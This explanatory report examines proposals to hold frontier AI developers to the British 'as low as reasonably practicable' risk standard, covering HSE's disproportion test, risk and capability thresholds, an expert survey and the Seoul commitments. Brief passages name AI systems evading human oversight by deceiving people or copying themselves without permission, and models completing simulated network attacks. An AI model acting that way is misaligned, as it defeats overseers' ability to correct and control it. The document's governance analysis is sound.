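# Proposals to make frontier AI developers reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable

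## What reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" requires

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is a standard in British safety law. It requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The standard developed in coal mining and nuclear power and now applies throughout British workplace safety law. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers, think tanks, legislators and government bodies proposed rules for frontier AI. Some of these proposals adopt the ALARP duty, while others mention it as one option or use a related test.

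*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced models of the day, so the systems that qualify change as models improve. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds these systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

These companies must decide how much risk is acceptable because their largest decisions always leave some risk. Koessler and colleagues consider decisions such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a finished model, and harms such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists with biological weapons and AI systems that evade human control. In their example, a company that deploys a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor uses it to acquire a biological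 weapon. The company accepts that increase whether or not anyone there has calculated it.

Established industries try to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance. They then estimate the risk and add safeguards until it meets the criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that this process fits frontier AI badly. Most AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose systems, and the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form. Frontier AI developers lack a criterion for acceptable risk, and ALARP is one candidate.

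### The test in Edwards v National Coal Board

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the main British statute on workplace safety, requires the people or organisations that create a risk (dutyholders) to protect others "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, treats SFAIRP and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as interchangeable except in formal legal documents. Risk specialists prefer ALARP, according to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff.

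The courts had defined "reasonably practicable" before that Act existed. In 1949 the Court of Appeal decided a civil claim against the National Coal Board, the public body that ran Britain's mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, a passage miners used to get about underground. An owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable (CASCAIDr's case summary, 2017).

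Lord Justice Asquith explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* that such proof required the owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. If there was "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice, the owner had done enough.

This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis in two ways. First, the burden of proof falls on whoever creates the risk, so a regulator or an injured worker need not show that a missing safeguard was worth its cost. Second, a standard analysis supports a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs, whereas HSE tells its staff that under ALARP the presumption is that the dutyholder will adopt the measure. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to prevent five employees from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to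 prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not.

The legal basis for the test is narrower than its reputation suggests. SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the safety profession's trade press, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 Act under which HSE now enforces the duty. HSE acknowledges in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. Although the phrase is a judge's, the numbers practitioners use to apply it come from HSE.

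### The disproportion factor

HSE turns Asquith's scales into arithmetic with a disproportion factor, a number that multiplies the benefit of a measure before anyone compares it with the cost. The duty requires the measure unless

cost > disproportion factor × benefit.

At a factor of 1, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE has no formula for the factor, which is judged case by case on the principle that a greater risk justifies a greater disproportion. Its nuclear inspectors have rules of thumb that originated in evidence HSE gave to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they use 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high.

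Much depends on which costs and benefits are compared. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry body's copy of draft HSE guidance, counts installation, operation, training, maintenance and production lost during a shutdown as costs. It excludes "gold plating", meaning a deluxe measure where a standard one would do, and subtracts any money the measure saves from its cost. The benefits are the deaths, injuries and ill health prevented among workers and the public, and can include avoided evacuations.

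HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the regulator's fullest account of how it makes decisions, says that a dutyholder's ability to afford a measure is not a legitimate factor in assessing the measure's cost. A struggling company must therefore meet the same standard as a rich one.

The calculation converts prevented deaths into money using the value of preventing a fatality, which HSE put at about £1 million in 2001 prices. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of anyone's life. If an average person would pay £10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death.

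### Three bands of risk

The disproportion test governs how far to reduce a risk, but alone it would permit any risk, however large, that was expensive enough to remove. HSE addressed this with a tolerability-of-risk structure. In his 1986 report on the Sizewell B inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk was tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. In 2001 it extended the structure to workplace risks in general.

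| Band | Yearly risk of death, worker | Yearly risk of death, member of the public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | above about 1 in 1,000 | above about 1 in 10,000 | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable only if ALARP | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The activity may go ahead if further reduction would be grossly disproportionate |
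| Broadly acceptable | below about 1 in a million | below about 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually press for more |

HSE took these figures from risks that people already ran. The highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE reasoned that the limit for the public, who do not choose to live with a hazardous plant, should be at least ten times stricter. A limit ten times stricter also matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the yearly chance of electrocution at home. For new nuclear power stations, HSE also set a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for any member of the public, because designers could achieve it.

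"Tolerable" means something narrower here than "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. HSE also held in the 1992 text that the people who bear a risk should make the final judgement about whether it is tolerable, with experts advising them.

The two documents differ on how to treat the lowest risks. In 1992 HSE wrote that risks below the middle band needed no attention, provided that employers actually achieved those low levels. By 2001 its position was stricter. HSE would not usually demand further action in the lowest band, but the law still required dutyholders to take any reasonably practicable measure to reduce risk.

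HSE calls the figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". Construction, for example, had a fatality rate of about 1 in 21,000 workers in 1999/2000, far below the limit. So the ALARP test in the middle band usually determines how far risk must be reduced.

Measures of individual risk also leave out part of what people fear about a disaster, since a plant can expose each neighbour to a small risk and still be capable of killing all of them at once. For a single major industrial site, HSE proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned against applying it to very different hazards, such as a burst dam. The warning applies more strongly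 to frontier AI, because the gravest harms under discussion would not be confined to the area around a site or to a fixed population.

HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles. In its current account of its regulatory approach, HSE states that it still relies on them.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a chemical plant will run for another 25 years, with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people. A new protective system would halve that chance and cost £300,000 over the 25 years. Suppose also that the value of preventing a fatality is a round £2 million. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

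Halving the risk removes a 1-in-20,000 chance of the explosion each year. Over 25 years, with 20 lives at stake, the expected saving is

1/20,000 × 20 × 25 = 0.025 lives.

If a life is valued at £2 million, the benefit is worth £50,000. The system costs six times as much, so it fails a plain cost-benefit test. With a disproportion factor of 10, the most the plant's owner can be required to spend rises to £500,000, so the duty requires the owner to install the system.

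The outcome depends on the factor, which in turn depends on who the 20 people are. If they are neighbours who are always within range, each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the limit for the public, and HSE's rule of thumb for high public risks gives the factor of 10. If they are employees, the same risk is well inside the tolerable band. A factor of 3 would put the ceiling at £150,000, and the owner could argue that the system was not reasonably practicable.

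Even that argument would be weak. The inputs to such an analysis may in some cases be uncertain by a factor of three or more, according to UKOPA's checklist. If a measure's cost exceeds the ceiling by less than the uncertainty, that is not a compelling reason to refuse it, unless the dutyholder has already used cautious inputs. Here the £300,000 cost is only twice the £150,000 ceiling, so it would no longer exceed the ceiling if the true chance of an explosion were double the estimate.

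A similar calculation in the checklist shows how strongly the result depends on frequency. It considers an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240, with a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year over a plant's 25-year life. Eliminating that risk is worth only £8,200, so even if spending can exceed the benefit by a factor of 10, no more than about £82,000 is justified. This limit is proportional to the estimated likelihood, so an estimate that is ten times too low makes the limit ten times too low. This is a serious obstacle for frontier AI, because Koessler and colleagues regard current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable.

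### Good practice and the judge of compliance

British inspectors settle most ALARP questions by comparing a dutyholder's safeguards with relevant good practice, rather than by calculating costs and benefits. Good practice here means standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law after discussion with employers, trade unions, other government departments and professionals. A dutyholder who wants to depart from it must show that the alternative works at least as well. HSE says a cost-benefit analysis cannot undermine established good practice or be the only argument that a risk is ALARP.

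Where a new technology has no recognised good practice of its own, HSE expects dutyholders to follow whatever good practice does apply, look for further ways to reduce the risk, and compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, working from first principles. Common sense or professional judgement is often enough, and formal analysis is used where the hazard is serious and the answer is unclear. The 2001 document follows the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify withholding preventive measures.

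The duty does not require companies to eliminate all risk or adopt every conceivable safeguard, and an accident can happen even when the risk was ALARP. A strict practice does not become compulsory just because a few leading companies have adopted it. HSE tells its staff not to enforce such a practice until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. If the same rule governed frontier AI, one developer's unusually strong security measures would not automatically become compulsory for its rivals, and a public body would have to decide when they should.

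The dutyholder first judges whether it has reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's inspectors can challenge that judgement, and the courts make the final decision. For the most hazardous work, the operator needs permission before starting. A nuclear operator, for example, must satisfy the regulator with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough. An AI rule that copied the wording of the duty without an informed regulator to back it would leave developers to judge their own compliance.

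### Related standards and the questions for each proposal

Several other standards are easily confused with ALARP. ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", is the usual phrase in radiation protection, and HSE applies the same gross-disproportion test to it. A best-available-technology rule requires the most effective safeguards on offer, without weighing their cost against the particular risk. Reasonable care, the standard in negligence law, compares a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same circumstances and has no general gross-disproportion test. A fixed risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, and a developer who stays below it need do nothing more under that rule.

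HSE's structure combines several of these ideas. Its upper limit is a fixed threshold, its middle band uses a weighted comparison of costs and benefits, and good practice brings in the state of the art. HSE explained in 2001 that it would not rely on technology alone because a pure state-of-the-art rule would make furniture manufacturers keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

It helps to compare the proposals for frontier AI by what the duty requires of a developer, who judges whether the developer has complied, and how developers and regulators have responded.

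A proposal adopts the ALARP duty if it would make developers reduce risk until further measures become grossly disproportionate. It only describes the duty if it presents ALARP as one option among several, as Koessler and colleagues do in their list of possible criteria for accepting risk. It replaces the duty if it sets a different test, such as reasonable care or an acceptable level of residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Few frontier AI proposals adopt the duty outright. The choice of test can change which safeguards are required. The plant owner in the example could refuse the £300,000 system under plain cost-benefit analysis but, with neighbours at risk, would have to install it under ALARP.

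## Risk thresholds for frontier AI: the 2024 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI

In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain proposed a way for frontier AI developers to decide how much risk to accept. A developer would first set a limit on the risk itself, then use that limit to work out which abilities make a model too dangerous to release without further safeguards. It would base most of its decisions on tests for those abilities. They mention ALARP, but it is not the rule they recommend.

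### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold in this sense is a limit set in advance that calls for further action once a model crosses it. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what is measured.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, points out that better algorithms can produce a high-risk system with less computation than expected, while some very large models have only harmless abilities. It therefore treats compute as a first filter at best.

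A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for such abilities, but the risk from an ability also depends on who can use the model, how many of those people want to cause harm and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In Koessler and colleagues' example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not increase by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they refer to the harm that people want to avoid. But risk thresholds are harder to evaluate, since nobody can measure such a likelihood by testing the model.

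### Direct and indirect use

A developer can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk of a finished model and comparing the estimate with the limit before deciding on release. A developer can also use it indirectly, to help set capability thresholds, and then base the release decision on those. Koessler and colleagues recommend the indirect use for now and would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable. Even then, they want the thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

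Suppose a company decides that a new model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing $10 billion of damage by more than 0.1 percentage points. To use this limit directly, the company estimates how much its finished model raises that chance. If the estimate is 0.04 points, the model is within the limit.

To use the limit indirectly, the company works backwards from it to a capability threshold. Suppose that 20 criminal groups attempt such an attack each year and that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success without the model. The chance that one of them succeeds is then about 0.2% a year. The risk reaches the limit if the model raises each group's chance to 1.5 in 10,000, because the total becomes about 0.3%. The company therefore needs to set the threshold at the point where a model makes such groups 50% more likely to succeed, and to find a test that shows when a model has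 reached it.

A capability threshold depends on the safeguards in place. If access controls block half of the groups, only ten can use the model, and the same ability adds only 0.05 points. Koessler and colleagues therefore define a capability threshold by both a model's abilities and the safeguards that would be adequate for them.

The indirect method still needs every number in the example, including the number of attackers and their chances of success. But the company can estimate these numbers before it has a finished product waiting for release, and outsiders can examine the reasoning before any particular model depends on it.

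### How ALARP enters the proposal

Koessler and colleagues mention ALARP as one kind of risk acceptance criterion, alongside fixed limits. They note that other industries combine the two by setting an upper limit and requiring ALARP below it, as in the British tolerability bands. They offer this combination as an option for anyone designing an AI risk threshold. They do not propose that legislators impose ALARP on AI developers, and their recommendations to companies do not depend on it.

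Under a fixed limit of 0.1 points, the company in the example would need no more safeguards for a model that adds 0.04 points, but an ALARP duty below the limit could still require them.

Schuett, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, and colleagues including Choi later surveyed experts on this combination (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They invited 379 experts from government, business, academia and civil society, of whom 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They gave an average rating of 0.90 to the statement that, between the thresholds for broadly acceptable and unacceptable risk, AI companies should keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. A threshold for unacceptable risk averaged 1.25, and one for broadly acceptable risk averaged 0.91.

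Together, those three statements make up the British structure. Yet when Schuett and colleagues asked whether there should be two tiers of risk threshold, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risk, the average response was 0.02, and many participants were neutral or did not know. So the experts supported each part of the structure more clearly than the whole. The researchers also did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they concede that their questions may have implied that they were. The survey is decent evidence that AI policy experts find an ALARP duty reasonable when someone describes it to them, but the participants did not have to choose between ALARP and reasonable care or any other legal standard.

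### Limits in other industries

Koessler and colleagues illustrate explicit limits with figures from industries that already have them. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator uses the same limits as HSE does for members of the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year.

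Regulators disagree far more about how much risk of disaster to accept. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits in the paper range from a 1 in a million chance per year to 1 in 100 billion. The most lenient limit is 100,000 times the strictest, so an AI regulator who wanted to adopt an established limit would first have to choose among them.

A Dutch rule for accidents with multiple deaths falls between those extremes. It becomes stricter as the number of deaths rises:

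maximum yearly frequency = 1 / (1,000 × deaths²)

| Deaths in one accident | Maximum frequency | Expected deaths a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in a million |

Under this limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the number of deaths, although Koessler and colleagues describe it as falling exponentially. If it depended only on the expected number of deaths, ten times rarer would be enough. It therefore treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as much worse than 100 accidents that kill ten people each.

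The Dutch approach is also much stricter than the British one. At 50 deaths, the Dutch formula gives a limit of 1 in 2.5 million a year, whereas HSE's proposed limit for a major industrial site is 1 in 5,000, which is 500 times higher. For a catastrophe that killed a million people, which is within the range of harms discussed for frontier AI, the Dutch limit would be 1 in a quadrillion a year. No existing method could show that an AI system met such a limit, so extending a rule that works for chemical plants to much larger harms may amount to a ban.

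At a workshop that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held during the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, participants disagreed about whether AI should borrow from these industries at all. According to OECD.AI's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, some warned that frontier systems are new, change constantly, serve many purposes and have little accident history. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

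The reply is right about setting a limit, because HSE based its nuclear figures on everyday risks, not on a long record of reactor accidents. But to show that a particular reactor meets the limit, engineers need a model of how it can fail. This step is harder to transfer to frontier AI, which has no comparable model. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues seem to have seen both points. They leaned towards basing AI thresholds on those of other industries (0.61), but agreed somewhat more strongly that such thresholds might not be applicable to AI (0.82).

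Setting a risk threshold also requires choosing a unit. Aviation limits risk per flight-hour, and the nuclear limits are per year. The cybercrime example in the 2024 paper limits the risk added by each AI system, so ten systems could each stay below the limit while their combined risk reaches nearly ten times the limit. Ziosi and colleagues raise the same concern about any measure that counts only the risk added to a baseline, because the total can grow even if no single release looks alarming.

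### Three trade-offs in setting the level

If no existing risk threshold can be copied, someone has to make the choices behind a new one. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs, about the benefits of AI, the cost of safeguards and the treatment of uncertainty.

A society may accept more risk from a model that speeds up medical research than from one that only writes advertisements. But weighing harms against benefits is hard when the benefits go to a company and its customers while the risk falls on everyone. The surveyed experts gave mild support (0.59) to basing risk thresholds on cost-benefit analysis or similar methods, but Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to fields with high stakes and high uncertainty, where many harms are hard to quantify.

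A very strict risk limit may be cheap to meet in one area and ruinously expensive in another. ALARP requires weighing the cost of each safeguard separately, whereas cost affects a fixed threshold only when someone sets the number. If a new monitoring technique later makes protection ten times cheaper, a developer who already meets a fixed threshold does not have to adopt it, but an ALARP duty may require the developer to do so.

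When risk estimates are uncertain, a threshold rule has to specify which estimate must stay below the limit. In the earlier example, the company's best estimate was an increase of 0.04 percentage points. If that could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true increase might be 0.4 points, four times the limit. A cautious rule would compare the upper estimate with the limit and stop the release, while a rule based on the best estimate would allow it. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues strongly agreed (1.38) that thresholds should allow for uncertainty, for instance through safety margins. For AI risk, the margin may have to be so wide that its size matters more than the threshold.

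### Objections to risk thresholds

The most serious objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues accept this and therefore advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds. They still want companies to define risk thresholds, because a capability threshold without one has no stated justification. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a company that states no limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, which outsiders then find difficult to examine.

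This answer justifies writing down a limit but does not make the limit precise. A threshold derived from a poor estimate can look more scientific than it is. Participants at the Paris workshop noted that putting a probability on a threshold can hide the value judgements behind it.

Another objection is that frontier AI is a general-purpose technology, so no risk model could cover every way in which it might contribute to harm. An aircraft has one main job and a known set of ways to fail at it, whereas people use language models for almost anything. Koessler and colleagues recommend starting with a limited number of defined scenarios, advice that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats. This makes the task manageable, but any scenario that nobody has modelled then counts as zero risk. The total is therefore a minimum, and a company that compares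 it with a limit for the whole system will understate the danger.

Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to estimate their risks as low. A developer can release its model without further expense if its estimate falls just below a fixed limit, but an estimate just above the limit could delay the release for months. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that companies may downplay risks, intentionally or not, to stay below thresholds scored 1.44, among the highest of all 98 statements.

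Koessler and colleagues' recommendation reduces this problem, because a low estimate would not be enough to clear a model for release if capability tests guided the decision. But companies have the same incentive when they set the capability threshold. A company that underestimates the number of attackers, or their chances of success, will conclude that only a very capable model could breach the limit, and it will set the threshold too high.

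ALARP also gives companies an incentive to underestimate risk, because a lower estimate reduces the most they can be required to spend on safety. But the benefit of a lower estimate is gradual, with no threshold below which all further obligations end.

Publishing the estimates would help because others could then find the errors. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also calls for this, but from a much more pessimistic position. MIRI expects that building superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster. It challenges any laboratory that considers the chance of catastrophe acceptably low to publish its estimate of that chance, and predicts that such beliefs would prove poorly justified.

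### Who should set and check the thresholds

Koessler and colleagues want companies to define risk thresholds now, but they think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate ones to define them. The public bears the risk, and a company that sets its own threshold profits from a lenient one.

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed firmly rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43). They also rejected having companies set thresholds at first and governments take over later (−1.03), which is close to the sequence in the 2024 paper. They were less sure about thresholds set solely by governments, which also scored below zero (−0.42). They preferred a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

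Participants preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system exceeds a threshold. They were evenly divided or undecided (0.00) on whether risk estimates are too unreliable for exceeding a risk threshold to trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. But they agreed (1.49) that a company whose system exceeds a threshold should examine it further before deploying it.

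### Uptake since 2024

The paper has influenced how people discuss thresholds more than how companies set them. Participants in an OECD public consultation named it more often than any other resource. The Frontier Model Forum cited it and used the same three categories, but called risk thresholds "currently challenging to implement" and described capability thresholds as an effective compromise. The paper also recommends capability thresholds, but it recommends that companies derive them from a stated limit on risk.

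Companies had not done this by the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 12 developers and found that none stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, or documented a process for deciding on that level. Private-sector participants in the survey had also been unenthusiastic about the idea. Their average score for the statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds was −0.08, compared with 0.70 among everyone else.

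Without a limit on risk, the wording of capability thresholds tends to stay vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that "meaningful uplift", the phrase developers use for the help a model might give to someone building a biological weapon, lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds, although governments had made such a set a goal at the 2024 Seoul summit.

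In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to apply the indirect method. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, they tried to derive a common minimum threshold for cyberattacks from the harm a model would be expected to add. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They then subtracted the damage that would occur without AI and added up the results.

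By one estimate, unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was released to selected organisations in April 2026, would add about $68 billion of damage a year. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, the level at which a Californian law treats an incident as catastrophic, access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

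Anterola and colleagues describe most of their inputs as their own illustrative assumptions, and their starting figure for global cybercrime, $500 billion a year, could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The comparison with the Californian figure is also loose, because that figure refers to a single incident, whereas about 73% of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, each of which does relatively little damage. A measure of expected harm treats a thousand small frauds and one large disaster as equal if the totals match, which the Dutch rule exists to prevent. Anterola and colleagues also overstate the 2024 paper's position when they say it recommends expected harm as the unit for misuse thresholds.

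Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once it can complete, even occasionally, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, while the earlier models in the comparison never did. Anterola and colleagues say that this threshold would stand even if the damage figures changed, because it marks the point at which models first completed the whole attack. Koessler and colleagues had intended such estimates of harm to determine where a threshold is set, but here the estimate only helped to explain why the threshold mattered.

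The method produced no number for biological weapons because there was too little evidence to estimate how much AI raises an attacker's chance of completing every stage of an attack. An attacker must complete several stages in sequence, and some depend more on materials and laboratory skill than on information.

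## The Seoul commitments on intolerable risk

In May 2024, a month before Koessler and colleagues published their proposal, sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to state in advance how much risk from their models would be too much. The British government had suggested much the same thing the previous autumn and mentioned ALARP as an example of how a developer might decide what risk to accept. The companies' promise contains nothing equivalent.

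### The British guidance of October 2023

Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies. Alongside the request, it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which listed nine processes that a good policy might include. The government said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of them.

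One of the nine, responsible capability scaling, involves deciding in advance how to respond as models become more capable. A developer would specify "risk thresholds", the risk assessment results that would trigger particular safeguards. The government used the term more loosely than Koessler and colleagues later did. In its example, which included no probability, a company aims not to deploy a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. The company would then turn this aim into specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached the threshold. The government also suggested lower buffer thresholds, so that a company would act before a model reached the most worrying level.

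At each threshold, the developer would proceed only with specified safeguards in place. It would then assess the residual risk, since those safeguards might be insufficient. It would also prepare to pause training or restrict access if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

For the residual-risk stage, the government wrote that developers may use risk acceptance criteria, such as accepting a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The criterion was optional for AI developers, although British employers had been under a duty to meet the same standard for almost half a century. The government did not explain how a developer should weigh the cost of a safeguard against the risk, or who would review the result.

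### Anthropic's policy compared with the guidance

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, March 2024) compared the guidance with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of this kind. The team worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Four researchers each picked the six government practices they considered essential to reducing catastrophic risk, then assessed Anthropic against the practices that at least two of them had picked.

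Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter security and deployment rules at each higher level. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's tentative test for ASL-4 was whether AI had become the primary source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons.

The researchers praised Anthropic for committing to pause if its safeguards were not ready, but found the thresholds too vague for outsiders to verify. They also thought the ASL-4 test probably allowed too much risk. They cited an estimate that, even without AI, the chance of a biological weapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people is above 1% a year. AI would become the primary source of risk only when it added at least that much. In other industries, the limits they found for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in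 10 billion a year to 1 in 10,000, so even the most lenient was 100 times lower than 1%.

A threshold that depends on the existing risk also moves when that risk changes. If advances in biotechnology raised the risk without AI to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% before the ASL-4 rules applied. Anderson-Samways and colleagues therefore recommended setting the threshold at a fixed amount of added risk.

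Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested placing the ASL-4 threshold within the range of maximum risk limits used in other industries, and the ASL-3 threshold about 100 times lower, near the level that regulators often treat as broadly acceptable. These figures resemble the boundaries of the British bands, but HSE applies its limits to the risk people face from a working plant with its safeguards in place, while the proposed thresholds apply to a model's risk before safeguards. A model above the upper threshold would therefore need stronger protection but would not have to be withdrawn.

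### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

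AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, has eight numbered clauses:

- **Clause I:** Companies will assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They will consider both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.
- **Clause II:** They will set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They will monitor how close a model is to a threshold, explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations.
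- **Clause III:** They will explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds.
- **Clause IV:** If a model reaches a threshold, they will continue only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below it. If no safeguards can achieve this, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
- **Clause V:** They will keep investing in their ability to do all this, and will identify further safeguards "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds".
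- **Clause VI:** They will assign internal responsibilities and sufficient resources.
- **Clause VII:** They will publish how they are carrying out the first six clauses, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information.
- **Clause VIII:** They will explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's compliance with it.

A company can define its thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. The only general condition is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed them.

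This freedom makes clauses II and IV hard to combine. Under clause II, a threshold marks a risk that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, but clause IV has the company compare that threshold with the risk that remains after safeguards are added. This works if the threshold is a probability of harm. Suppose a company's limit is a 0.1 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of a major cyberattack. A model that would add 0.5 points without safeguards crosses the threshold, and safeguards that reduce the increase to 0.05 points bring it back below.

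It works less well if the threshold is a capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. A filter that blocks such requests does not remove the ability, so the company must decide whether the filter is "adequate", and the commitments provide no test for that. A few months later, the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed (1.13 on a scale from −2 to 2) that it was still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities.

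### What the governments promised

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The signatories included the United States, Britain, France, India, Japan, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

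The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be "severe" without appropriate safeguards. They hoped to have proposals to consider before the Paris summit. They singled out the dangers of models that meaningfully help non-state groups acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and of models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

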